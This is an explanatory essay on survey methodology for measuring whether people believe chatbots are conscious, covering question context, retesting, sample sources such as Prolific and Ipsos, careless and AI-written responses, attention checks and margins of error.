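Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, distinguishes "ironic" from "unironic" talk about minds. A reader who says the heroine of a novel is jealous is speaking ironically in this sense, because nobody thinks she has real feelings. Someone who says their dog is anxious during a thunderstorm means it and would stand by it if questioned. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, almost certainly meant it in 2022 when he said its language model LaMDA was conscious. He sought legal representation for the model and lost his job.

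Most users risk nothing by calling their chatbot conscious, so their sincerity is harder to judge. Shevlin suspects that many users of companion apps are at least partly playing, and that some don't know whether to take their own words seriously. Shevlin also thinks the pretence is hard to keep up, because companies design these products to make people sincerely believe they have minds. If that is right, a user could call a chatbot conscious as a joke and months later say the same thing and mean it.

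Six of the ten attitudes that Peters distinguishes fall short of full belief. The right-hand column below lists a possible way to detect each one.

| Attitude | Someone who says "this chatbot is conscious" | Possible check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic pretence | A marketer who wants the product to sound impressive | Ask whether they would say it under oath |
| Conformist affirmation | A respondent who thinks a yes is the expected answer | Say first that many people hold each view |
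| Allegiance affirmation | A member of a fan forum who is siding with the group | Ask privately, away from the forum |
| Imaginative affirmation | A user who treats it as true while chatting, as with a cartoon character | Ask whether it is true outside the chat |
| Acceptance | A cautious person who acts as if it were true, in case it is | Ask for a probability |
| In-between belief | A person who sincerely says so but whose quick reactions suggest otherwise | Time how fast they pair "chatbot" with "aware" and with "unaware" |

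The other four attitudes are full beliefs, ranging from a newcomer's reasonable mistake to a delusion. None of the checks is foolproof. A forum member may be just as loyal in private, and someone may give a high probability out of caution.

Asking people whether they have ever held a belief doesn't show how long they held it. Shevlin cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third of whom said they had at some point believed their chatbot to be sentient or conscious. A yes could come from someone who was convinced for a minute during one strange conversation or from someone who has believed it for years.

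### Answers made up on the spot

A person who has never thought about whether chatbots feel anything can still quickly answer a question about it, but the answer may depend on whatever the question brings to mind.

*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes two surveys that fit this explanation. In one, Ladak and Caviola asked people to imagine a video call in the year 2200 with a new colleague, Emma, who seemed entirely human. Participants then learned that Emma was an AI and that experts unanimously agreed she had real feelings, yet 70% attributed more sentience to an ant than to her. In the other, by Dreksler and colleagues, the median American gave a 50% chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2050. Different people answered the two surveys, and someone could consistently believe that some future AI will feel but that Emma would not. Still, people with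 settled views would probably not have seemed so open to the general idea and so doubtful about a case designed to convince them.

Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested how much context affects people's answers. In November 2024 they recruited US adults without specialist knowledge of AI and kept 470 after exclusions. They randomly assigned participants to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. The "machine" video explained how a language model predicts the next word. The "tool" video covered everyday uses, such as summarising text, and the "companion" video presented language models as social partners that could connect with people. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of forty mental capacities.

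| Capacities | Average after the companion video | Average in the other three groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All forty | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The overall difference of 0.36 points is 6% of the scale's length. Chen and colleagues do not standardise it, but their confidence intervals imply about 0.4 standard deviations, usually considered a small to medium effect. The difference remained when they left out the five capacities that the companion video mentioned, so participants were not just repeating what they had heard. Participants may still have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

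The machine and tool videos did not lower the ratings, but people who watched any of the three videos were more confident in their ratings than people who watched none (4.95 versus 4.47 out of 7). Asking "How sure are you?" is therefore a poor test of whether someone holds a settled belief, because a few minutes of almost any information about language models can make people more confident.

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities, and the companion video again raised the ratings. This time some participants first answered eight factual questions with the help of a fictitious language model called Theta, whose answers were sometimes wrong or self-contradictory. Among those who had watched the companion video, people who had already used Theta's answers gave cognitive capacities an average of 5.41, against 5.83 for those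 who had not. (The videos made no overall difference to how often people agreed with Theta.)

If five minutes of video can change answers this much, an advertisement for a companion app or the earlier pages of a questionnaire can too. The change matters most when researchers use a low cut-off for counting a rating as belief, because the average rating for emotional capacities stayed near the bottom of the scale even after the companion video. It is therefore best to ask about minds before presenting anything else that describes chatbots, and to publish the full questionnaire in the order participants saw it. Chen and colleagues did not measure how long the effect lasts.

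### Asking what people meant

The easiest check is to follow a yes with an open question, such as "What did you have in mind when you said that it has experiences?" An answer like "it remembers my name" suggests the respondent meant intelligence, while "it gets lonely when I'm away" suggests they meant experience. Asking what someone had in mind works better than asking why they think so, because people can make up a reason as easily as they can make up an opinion.

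Someone then has to read the answers. Graziano and Christian tried counting words instead but gave up, partly because many people began with "I think that consciousness is...", which made thinking look more important than it was. In a large survey, researchers can ask the open question to a random few hundred of the people who said yes and apply the proportions they find to the rest.

Respondents' explanations have already changed how researchers interpret some answers. Many people who denied that Emma had feelings said an AI lacks the necessary biology. Their denial seems to follow from a general view about what can have feelings, so a more lifelike chatbot might not change their minds.

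### Asking again a few weeks later

A second interview can help show whether a yes reflects a belief. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, five believe that a chatbot is conscious, 55 believe that it isn't, and 40 have no view and are equally likely to say yes or no each time they're asked.

| | Yes in the second interview | No in the second interview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes in the first interview | 15 | 10 |
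| No in the first interview | 10 | 65 |

Public opinion looks stable because 25% said yes in both interviews, but only 15 people said yes both times, and ten of those were coin-tossers who happened to get the same result again. The researcher can work this out from the table by subtracting the 10 people who switched from yes to no, which leaves five real believers. This works because, with a fair coin, as many people will go from yes to yes by luck as from yes to no.

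Real respondents without a view are unlikely to split evenly between yes and no. If they say yes only a quarter of the time, the researcher should subtract only a third of those who switch from yes to no. A third interview would help estimate the right fraction. The gap between interviews is also a compromise, because after a day people remember and repeat their answers, while after a year they may have changed their minds for good reasons or be using a very different chatbot.

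Repeating a survey with new people is a sensible way to follow the public as a whole, but it cannot show how many individuals would give the same answer twice. Chen and colleagues recruited a new sample for their second experiment, and Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, excluded anyone who had taken an earlier wave of the AIMS survey.

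### Looking for contradictions

We might expect someone who sincerely thinks a chatbot feels pain to object when people mistreat it. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) includes ratings from 0 to 100 of how far the system can experience pain or pleasure and how wrong it would be to harm it. A respondent who gives 80 for the first and 0 for the second may not have meant the 80.

But people can think something has feelings and not care about it, or care about something they think feels nothing. Many people, for example, accept that pigs suffer and still eat bacon. A mismatch between a respondent's stated belief and their concern is a good reason to ask a follow-up question, but not to exclude the respondent.

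Some apparent contradictions between survey answers come from how the questions are worded. Anthis and colleagues report that in 2023, about one in five US adults said that some AI was sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. These answers are consistent, because a person can support rights for sentient AI without thinking that any exists yet.

Researchers can also check whether one person's ratings are consistent. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) reports a study in which 123 South Korean adults each rated 99 AI-written passages for how conscious the AI seemed. The researchers coded every passage for eight features, such as emotion, fluency and self-reflection. According to *AI models as consciousness attributors*, only 82 people's ratings had a statistically significant relationship to those features.

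The other 41 may have been guessing, but a firm sceptic who gave all 99 passages the lowest rating would also show no relationship, and so would someone who judged by a ninth feature that nobody had coded. Showing a few passages twice would help to identify the guessers, because a sceptic would repeat the same rating and a guesser often would not.

### Politeness and other social habits

Surveys can only record what people are willing and able to say. Peters points out that earlier studies of whether people consider AI conscious had relied entirely on self-reports. Behaviour might reveal beliefs that people will not report, but someone who apologises to a chatbot may half-believe it has a mind or may just be polite.

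Research from the 1990s favours manners. Experimenters found that people apply etiquette, stereotypes and other social habits to computers, a finding that became famous as "computers are social actors". As Anthis and colleagues explain, people can respond this way out of habit, without any belief that the computer is like a human. In fact, users treated computers socially while saying that it was inappropriate to apply social norms to machines, according to Peters, Ohlsen and colleagues (2026), in *Altered neural processing of evaluative feedback from presumed conscious AI*. (The lead author is a psychologist in Münster, not the philosopher Peters.)

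Later studies partly support the finding. Anthis and colleagues cite several in which effects seen when people interact with each other also appeared when they interacted with computers. In one of these experiments, 167 students watched either a human or a robot ask them to sign a petition for robot rights. Overall, 46% said they would sign. Who asked made no detectable difference, although a sample of that size could easily miss a gap of ten percentage points.

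The resemblance has limits, though. Peters and colleagues point to experiments in which people's brains responded differently to feedback depending on whether they thought it came from a human or a computer. Habits also change as people get used to a technology. Regular users of voice assistants, for example, have developed their own routines and commands for talking to them. So a result about desktop computers in the 1990s may not hold for chatbots today.

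Politeness can be a poor way to find people who believe a chatbot is conscious, even if they are much more likely than others to be polite to it. Suppose that ten people in a hundred are believers, and that nine of those ten apologise after being rude to the chatbot. If 40% of the other ninety also apologise, out of habit, then 45 people apologise and only nine of them are believers. A researcher who counted apologies would overestimate belief more than fourfold. Counting the people who apologise to a chatbot but not to a ticket machine would be more informative.

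### Reluctance to harm, and grief

Refusing to hurt a chatbot seems like stronger evidence than thanking it that a person believes it has a mind, especially when refusing means giving up money. Allen and Caviola had people play three rounds of a game with a language model. In each round, a player could take a small bonus by "harming" the model, which then produced a long description of its suffering and a plea to stop. If the player declined, the model produced a message of gratitude or relief.

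*The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* reports that players took the bonus in about 1.8 of the three rounds on average, so they gave it up in about 1.2. Yet before the game they had rated the model's capacity to suffer at an average of only 9.5, on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (as much as a human). Afterwards the average was 15.1, and players tended to regard the model's cries of pain as pretence. *Moral Concern for AI* reports a version with 498 Americans and GPT-4o, in which players took the bonus in an average of 1.4 rounds and so gave up the money more than half the time.

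Many of the players who refused to harm the AI said that it was "just wrong", or that it would reflect badly on a person's character. If that was their real reason, their refusals are weak evidence about whether they thought the AI had a mind. But a rating of 9.5 is still above zero, and a player who sees a slight chance of real suffering could reasonably give up a few cents to avoid causing it, and might still call the pleading an act. Others may have refused because they found the pleading unpleasant to read.

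Researchers could learn more by offering players more money. A player who refuses ten cents but accepts fifty dollars was probably being decent because it cost little, while one who refuses fifty dollars may really think the choice matters. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* suggests a similar test of whether people would give up resources meant for themselves, or for relieving human suffering, to ease the apparent pain of an AI companion.

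Grief is harder to interpret because researchers cannot easily put a price on it. When the company behind the companion app Replika removed its erotic features, many users reported distress and compared their relationship with the chatbot to one with a human partner. Real distress does not necessarily show that users believe a chatbot has a mind, since people also cry over characters in novels and soldiers have held funerals for robots. Researchers can at least ask grieving users what upsets them when a company changes or withdraws a model. An answer like "it must have been frightened" attributes an experience to the chatbot, while "I miss our conversations" describes the user's own loss.

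### Brain responses to a supposedly conscious AI

Peters and colleagues looked for a reaction that people cannot easily fake. Their 40 participants, mostly women in their early twenties, each had a recorded conversation with a stranger. The researchers then told them that the stranger, ChatGPT and a new AI called AICA-2, described as capable of conscious processing, would rate their personality. AICA-2 did not exist, and none of the feedback was real. Participants saw one adjective at a time, each followed by a coloured circle for positive, neutral or negative feedback, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity.

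The story had a modest effect on what participants said. They rated AICA-2 as more conscious than ChatGPT by 0.37 standard deviations, and the human as far more conscious than either.

About a third of a second after the circle appeared, electrodes towards the back left of the head picked up a stronger response to AICA-2 than to ChatGPT. Researchers associate this response with attention. The difference was small, about 0.16 standard deviations, and the response to AICA-2 was not detectably different from that to the human. Participants who saw a bigger gap in consciousness between the two AIs also tended to have a bigger gap in this response (a correlation with a magnitude of 0.43).

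The matching electrodes on the right showed no significant difference between the three judges. In the planned analysis, a later response, which researchers associate with fuller evaluation, differed between the human and each AI but not between the two AIs. It did differ between the AIs further forward on the head, but the researchers chose that spot after looking at the data and say the finding needs replication.

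The study supports the idea that describing an AI as conscious can change how people attend to its judgements, but it does not show that the participants believed the description. They already knew ChatGPT, while AICA-2 was new to them and they had to sign a usage agreement for it. Either difference could have drawn their attention. Telling half of the participants that ChatGPT was the conscious system and AICA-2 the ordinary one would help separate the effect of the label from the effect of novelty. It would still not show what percentage of participants believed the label, because no known strength of brain response marks the point at which a person believes.

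## Choosing the sample and removing false answers

A survey with clear questions can still give a wrong figure for the public if the people who take part differ from the people who don't, or if some participants click through without reading. Both problems are most serious in online surveys that anyone can sign up for, and several of the best-known figures on belief in AI minds come from such surveys.

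### Where respondents come from

To draw a probability sample, a pollster needs a list of nearly everyone in the population. In the United States this is often the Postal Service's list of home addresses. The pollster picks addresses at random, mails them invitations, and asks whoever joins to answer online surveys from time to time. People cannot join without an invitation. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* explains that the method is still imperfect because the pollster knows each address's chance of selection, but not the chance that the person living there will join or keep answering.

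People sign themselves up for opt-in panels, after seeing an advertisement or visiting a site that offers rewards. Some companies run their own panel, while others, known as marketplaces, supply respondents from many panels. To make a sample resemble the country's population, the company usually sets quotas, such as a certain number of women over 55, and turns people away once a quota is full. Crowdwork sites such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) are opt-in panels whose members choose paid studies from a list.

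In 2021, Pew compared three probability panels with three opt-in samples by asking almost 30,000 people about voting, health, work and family life, and checking the results against official statistics. Across 28 measures, the probability panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. But the probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points, because they contained too many politically engaged people, while two of the opt-in samples came within a point.

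There are no official statistics on belief in chatbot minds, so survey results can't be checked against them. Readers have to judge a figure partly by how the researchers found their respondents. The phrase "nationally representative" doesn't help much, because researchers have no agreed list of characteristics on which a sample must match the population, according to The Journalist's Resource, a site that explains research to reporters.

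| Sample | How people get in | What the researchers match to the population |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pew's own panel | Random selection of home addresses | Gender, race, ethnicity, party, education and more |
| AIMS surveys | Commercial opt-in panels | Age, gender, region, race or ethnicity, education, income |
| Prolific's standard "representative sample" | Opt-in crowdwork site | Age, sex, ethnicity |
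| 2024 ChatGPT study by Colombatto and colleagues | Opt-in crowdwork site (Prolific) | Age, gender |

Anthis and colleagues call the AIMS samples nationally representative, and the samples closely match the census on six characteristics, but the respondents came from commercial panels, including Ipsos iSay, Dynata and Disqo. The researchers weighted the answers to correct the remaining mismatches with the census, counting each answer from an underrepresented group as slightly more than one and each answer from an overrepresented group as slightly less.

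Prolific sets quotas for fewer characteristics. Its oldest age group starts at 55, so a sample can fill that quota without including anyone over 70. The company warns that everyone in such a sample is a Prolific user.

In an earlier study of online samples, Pew Research Center found that how closely a sample matched the population on gender, age, race, ethnicity and education did little to predict how accurate its estimates were. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* (2026) compares nine sources with 13,053 respondents in total. The samples that relied most on quotas matched the population most closely, even in political attitudes, but their respondents paid less attention. About 70% of those respondents answered on a phone, compared with fewer than 10% in the other samples. Prolific's respondents were among the most attentive.

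### The same questions on two panels

For *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) asked two samples of US adults the AIMS questions in November and December 2024. One sample came from Ipsos and its partner panels, as in earlier AIMS surveys. The other came from Prolific, using its "representative sample" option.

| | Ipsos and partners | Prolific |
| --- | --- | --- |
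| Respondents | 1,099 | 1,510 |
| Sentient AI already exists: yes | 17% | 11% |
| Sentient AI already exists: no | 45% | 64% |
| Sentient AI already exists: not sure | 38% | 25% |
| Sentient AI is possible: yes | 35% | 41% |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Has had none of the listed experiences with AI | 48% | 16% |

A researcher who used only Prolific would have reported about a third fewer people who believe that sentient AI exists, and a clear majority who say it doesn't. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI also differed, at 66% in the Ipsos sample and 57% in the Prolific sample.

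Even after weighting, the two samples gave significantly different answers on 82% of the items. That figure overstates the problem, because with more than a thousand people in each sample, a difference of a few points can be statistically significant without mattering much, but the 19-point difference in "no" answers is large enough to matter.

Prolific users had more experience with AI but were less likely to think that any existing AI was sentient. They were more likely to think that sentient AI was possible, so they were not just more dismissive of the idea.

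### Why reweighting would not close the gap

The samples differed in education and religion. Only 0.7% of the Prolific sample had not finished high school, compared with 10% of the Ipsos sample, and 36% of the Prolific sample were non-religious, compared with 22% of the Ipsos sample. If such differences explained the gap in attitudes, researchers could use Prolific, which is quick, and correct the results by weighting.

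To find out, Pauketat and colleagues used the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a method economists developed to study pay gaps. It splits the gap between two groups' averages into a part that differences in the groups' make-up explain and a part that they don't. In an invented example, respondents rate how much of a mind AI has, from 0 to 100, and the survey measures only one characteristic, how much they read about AI.

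| | Average among people who read little | Average among people who read a lot | Share who read a lot | Overall average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ipsos | 40 | 50 | 30% | 43 |
| Prolific | 32 | 42 | 60% | 38 |

In both samples, people who read a lot give ratings 10 points higher than people who don't, and they make up 60% of the Prolific sample but only 30% of the other. That difference alone would make Prolific's average 3 points higher. It is actually 5 points lower, so something else must account for 8 points. Reweighting the Prolific sample so that only 30% read a lot lowers its average to 35 and widens the gap from 5 points to 8.

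The Ipsos sample averaged 45.6 for mind perception and the Prolific sample averaged 40.6. The characteristics in the model, which included age, sex, income, politics and contact with AI, explained minus 44% of this 5-point gap. Based on these characteristics, Prolific users would be expected to score about 2 points higher than the Ipsos sample, which leaves about 7 points unexplained. For moral concern about AI, the characteristics explained 4% of the gap.

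Weighting can remove only the part of a gap that measured characteristics explain. Here, those characteristics explained almost none of the gap or predicted one in the opposite direction, so weighting on them would have left the gap about the same or widened it. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that other factors, or complicated combinations of the ones they measured, may be responsible. Their analysis covered six attitude scales but not the question of whether sentient AI exists, so the gap between 17% and 11% on that question could have a different cause.

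In the decomposition, respondents who read and watched more about AI also tended to attribute more mind to it. This casts doubt on the idea that Prolific users were sceptical because they knew AI better. They may have already thought about AI minds when answering other studies, or they may have read the questions more carefully, but nobody measured either possibility.

Weighting also cannot bring in people who would never join a panel. OPRE (2024), a US government research office, notes that 5% of adults do not use the internet at all and that people without access are probably only a small part of those who would never join. Gallup advises against using opt-in samples for topics closely tied to internet access, and reliance on chatbots is such a topic because people who are never online cannot rely on one.

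### How careless answers inflate rare beliefs

Suppose 5% of people believe a chatbot is conscious, and 12% of a survey's respondents pick at random among "yes", "no" and "not sure". The other 88% answer truthfully, and the believers among them make up 4.4% of the sample. A third of the random pickers also say yes, which adds 4 percentage points. The researcher reports that 8.4% of people believe the chatbot is conscious, but almost half of those "yes" answers were picked at random.

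The error is larger if the careless respondents say yes to everything, and it depends heavily on how common the belief is:

| True share of believers | Reported if 12% pick at random | Reported if 12% always say yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4.9% | 12.9% |
| 5% | 8.4% | 16.4% |
| 20% | 21.6% | 29.6% |
| 50% | 48.0% | 56.0% |

Random answers barely change the result for a belief that half the population holds, but they multiply a 1% belief almost fivefold.

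Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes an opt-in survey in which 12% of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. It also examines a December 2023 opt-in poll that made headlines because 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew repeated the question word for word on its probability panel a month later, 3% agreed.

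In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) studied 11,114 people from an online marketplace whom Pew surveyed in November 2024. Pew uses "bogus respondents" to mean people who make no effort to answer truthfully and just want the reward. Seven percent of the sample answered yes to at least ten of fifteen yes-or-no questions, many of them about uncommon things. In Pew's earlier comparison, only 1% to 2% of people on probability panels did much the same.

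Careless answers may have added some yeses to the Ipsos sample, but most of the difference between it and the Prolific sample comes from people who chose "not sure" instead of "no". In the Prolific sample, 11% said yes and 64% said no, compared with 17% and 45% in the Ipsos sample. If 7% of the Ipsos respondents said yes to everything and the rest held the same views as Prolific users, the yeses would rise to 17%, but the noes would fall only to 60%. Random clicking would produce the same rise if 27% of respondents did it, and the noes would still be at 56%.

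Careless answers can also make unrelated things look linked. Suppose a survey has a thousand sincere respondents, 100 of whom use a companion app, and 5% of both users and non-users believe that chatbots are conscious. If another seventy people say yes to every question, the survey will appear to include 170 app users, 75 of whom (44%) believe that chatbots are conscious. The share among non-users will still be 5%. A researcher could easily publish these results and wrongly conclude that companion apps make people believe in chatbot minds.

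A rise in false answers can look like a social trend. A Bible Society report claimed that monthly churchgoing in England and Wales had risen from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024. Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses* reports that the society withdrew it after the polling company, YouGov, found fraudulent responses in the 2024 data. NatCen's *No revival in sight* reports that church attendance in Britain is still below its pre-pandemic level.

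### Answers written by AI

Respondents can now have a chatbot answer for them, which Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) compare to pollution in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that people often confuse different versions of this problem. A person may ask a chatbot for help with one question, or give a program a survey link and let it complete the whole survey. A program might also keep up a false identity on a panel for months with no human involved, which is much harder to do.

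Survey participants commonly get help from AI. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, studied how participants use language models to answer open-ended questions. According to TechRound, they surveyed about 800 Prolific users, and nearly a third said they had used AI tools for at least some survey questions, though fewer than 10% did so very often.

Estimates of how many respondents are programs vary widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The researchers' test flagged 11% to 16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged responses looked more like the output of old-fashioned scripts than of chatbots. Differences in quality between human respondents mattered several times more. Quality was highest at companies that run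 their own panels and lowest on marketplaces.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) reports that between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests for AI, depending on which of seven platforms they came from. Of the people who took the same tests in person, 2.4% failed. If the tests caught every AI program and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the people online too, programs would make up about 4% of participants on the best platform and 40% on the worst.

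The two studies used different tests, which may account for some of the disagreement. The study with the low figures also has a conflict of interest. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded it, employs its lead author, Andrew Gordon, and built the detection tool. In a trial, the tool correctly identified all 125 surveys that AI systems had completed and all 124 that humans had. But Sean Westwood, a political scientist who showed in 2025 that AI could get into online surveys, objects that Prolific has not let outside researchers examine the tool. The trial also used only five AI systems, so it doesn't show how well the tool would catch a program designed to evade it. And the study recruited people with high approval ratings, who are probably less likely than newcomers to cheat.

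Probability panels are much safer than opt-in panels, mainly because cheating on them earns so little. In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?* (2026), Courtney Kennedy estimates that someone with five AI accounts on opt-in panels could make $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel has one account, takes fewer than two surveys a month and gets about $11 for each, so using AI would earn them at most about $22 a month.

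AI-written answers are a particular problem for surveys about chatbots. Someone who pastes "Does ChatGPT have experiences?" into ChatGPT and copies the reply gives the researcher the chatbot's answer instead of their own. But removing everyone who does this can distort a survey about reliance, because some of them are people it is meant to count. Suppose 20 people in 100 rely on chatbots uncritically, and 10 of them use one to fill in the survey, as do 8 of the other 80. If the researcher excludes all 18, only 10 of the remaining 82 rely on chatbots uncritically, and the estimate drops from 20% to 12%. It would be better to ask people whether they used a chatbot to answer, and to report the results with and without those who did.

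### What attention checks cost

An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it should get right, such as "Please choose 'strongly disagree' here". Pew's trap questions instead ask about things that almost nobody has done. In the 2024 survey, 10% of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that does not exist. 18% claimed at least one of four such things.

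Mercer compared these trap questions with two other ways of removing false answers. One was a commercial service that screens people before the survey. The other was to ask for names and addresses and keep only people who appeared in a national voter file. Mercer measured yes-saying and how much more often people chose an answer when it was listed first, which should make no difference to someone who is reading.

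| Method | Respondents removed | Said yes to 10 or more of 15 questions | Average advantage of coming first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 7% | 7 points |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 3 points |
| Commercial screening | 48% | 2% | 4 points |
| Voter file | 64% | 12% | 9 points |

Trap questions did about as well as the screening service while removing far fewer people. Checking respondents against the voter file made the results worse, because many careful respondents did not want to give their names and addresses, while many bogus ones gave a real voter's details, not necessarily their own.

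Removing false answers can make an estimate less accurate. Before screening, the survey showed Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied in the 2024 presidential election, which Trump narrowly won. Removing respondents who failed trap questions turned the tie into a three-point lead for Harris. The sincere respondents leaned too far towards Harris, and the bogus ones had offset this by disproportionately saying they had voted for Trump. Mercer thinks many bogus respondents simply name whoever won.

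Attention checks also remove some people who were paying attention. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people, 880 answer carefully and 120 click at random. Of the careful respondents, 5% believe chatbots have minds. Each check has four possible answers, so a random clicker passes a quarter of the time. A careful respondent fails by mistake 5% of the time.

| Number of checks | Careful people left | Random clickers left | Reported share of believers |
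| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 880 | 120 | 8.4% |
| 1 | 836 | 30 | 6.0% |
| 2 | 794 | 8 | 5.3% |

Two checks remove most of the error but also exclude 86 careful people. This is a good trade-off if their mistakes are random, but a worse one if the people who make them tend to be older or less fluent readers and hold different views about chatbots.

The rule for excluding participants can greatly affect who remains in the sample. Colombatto and colleagues excluded 82 people under a rule that required participants to get at least 70% of the checks in the advice task right. After each of forty questions, participants had a one-in-ten chance of being asked to recall the answer ChatGPT had just given. If the chances were independent, about four in ten participants faced between one and three checks, and a single mistake excluded them, since two out of three is only 67%. The checks tested memory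 as well as attention, so some people who failed them may have answered the question about consciousness carefully.

The published figure of 57% who gave ChatGPT some possibility of consciousness is based on the 410 people who remained after exclusions. Including the 82 excluded people would lower it to 48% if they had all chosen the lowest rating, or raise it to 64% if none had. The true figure is probably much closer to 57%, but a reader cannot tell without seeing the excluded answers.

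It therefore makes sense to write down the exclusion rule before collecting data and to publish the main result with and without the excluded answers. *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* supports putting two simple checks at the start of the survey. The checks raised the average response-quality score from 0.77 to 0.82, with the largest gains in the worst samples and little loss of representativeness. A survey about chatbots could also ask whether people have used a chatbot that doesn't exist, much as the AIMS supplement asked about invented names.

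### What a three-point margin covers

The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. For 1,099 people and a share of 50%, it is about 3 percentage points. If many pollsters each drew a random sample of that size, about nineteen out of twenty would get a result within 3 points of the true share.

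Two surveys can err in opposite directions, so the margin for the difference between them is larger, but not twice as large. With a margin of 3 points each, it is 3 × √2, or 4.2 points. The same method shows how much of the disagreement between published figures could be due to chance:

| Comparison | Gap | Margin for the difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIMS 2024, Ipsos against Prolific: "yes" | 6 points | 2.7 points |
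| AIMS 2024, Ipsos against Prolific: "no" | 19 points | 3.8 points |
| 17% (AIMS, 2025) against 57% (ChatGPT study, 2024) | 40 points | 5.7 points |

The formula assumes a random sample, which an opt-in panel is not. Gallup notes that the American Association for Public Opinion Research has published ways to calculate a margin of error for opt-in samples, but warns that this margin has limited value. Dominitz and Manski (2024) propose reporting a "total margin of error" that covers both chance and other errors. To calculate it, a researcher squares the typical chance error, adds the square of the largest plausible error from other sources, and takes the square root.

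For a survey of 1,099 people, the typical chance error is about 1.5 points. If the panel could also be off by 6 points, roughly the average error Pew found in opt-in samples, the total margin is √(1.5² + 6²), or 6.2 points. Surveying ten times as many people from the same panel would only reduce it to 6.0.

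## Allowing for answers people are reluctant to give

Respondents who understand a question and read it carefully may still not answer it honestly. Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good, can lead people to hide a belief that sounds foolish or a dependence that sounds lazy, making both seem rarer than they are. The same bias would lead respondents to exaggerate their AI use where people admire it, or how often they check a chatbot's answers where people expect them to.

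Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that a sensitive topic distorts an answer only under four conditions. The respondent must have in mind someone whose opinion matters to them, think that person could find out the answer, think they know which answer that person would prefer, and expect to suffer in some way for giving a different one. A man who tells an anonymous web form that his chatbot is conscious may have nobody in mind, but all four conditions may hold if his wife is reading over his shoulder. The person whose opinion matters can also be the respondent himself, who may not want to admit even in private that he can no longer write an email without a chatbot.

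Workers seem to hide their use of AI and also exaggerate their familiarity with it, which could bias survey answers in either direction. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they’ve developed a worse habit*, describes a survey of 2,037 working US adults for the software company WalkMe. In the survey, 32.5% admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own, and 28.3% admitted pretending in a meeting to know about AI. Both figures had fallen by more than 16 points in a year. We can't tell from the survey whether workers had become more honest with their colleagues or less honest with the pollster.

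Other companies' surveys also suggest that some workers hide their use of AI and others hide that they avoid it. EMARKETER's *Workers wary of AI but rely on it daily* reports that 45% of US employees have used AI at work without telling their supervisors. Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work (2026 Survey)* reports that 26% have secretly avoided or refused to use it. If an employer asked its staff how much they use AI, underreporting and overreporting could partly cancel out, so the total might look reasonable even if many individual answers were wrong.

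### Students and their peers

The best-known evidence that people under-report AI use comes from a study of 338 University of Chicago undergraduates by Ling, Kale and Imas. According to The Hechinger Report, 60% said in an anonymous survey that they used AI tools, while 90% said that the average student on campus did. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* explains that the two figures should be about equal if everyone is honest and well informed, because the respondents and their peers are the same population. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas estimates that the true share is about 90%, based partly on seeing ChatGPT open on students' laptops in class.

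The researchers then showed the result to another 98 undergraduates and asked them to explain it. Most explanations involved shame, such as not wanting to seem lazy or unable to do the work. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because these students were guessing at other people's motives. One student instead suggested that a small but visible group of heavy users makes everyone think AI use is normal. The Hechinger Report notes that students also tend to overestimate how much their peers drink, take drugs and have casual sex.

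The gap therefore combines two errors. If 70% of the students really used AI, ten of the thirty points would come from students hiding their own use and twenty from misjudging their peers. All thirty would come from hiding only if students judged their peers perfectly. The gap is thus a guide to the most that students are likely to have hidden, unless they underestimate their peers' use.

The 90% may also fail to estimate the share of students who use AI, because The Hechinger Report describes the students as answering yes or no about "the average student". If 60% of a college's students use AI, the average student is a user, and every respondent could correctly say yes. It would be safer to ask, "Out of 100 students here, how many use AI?"

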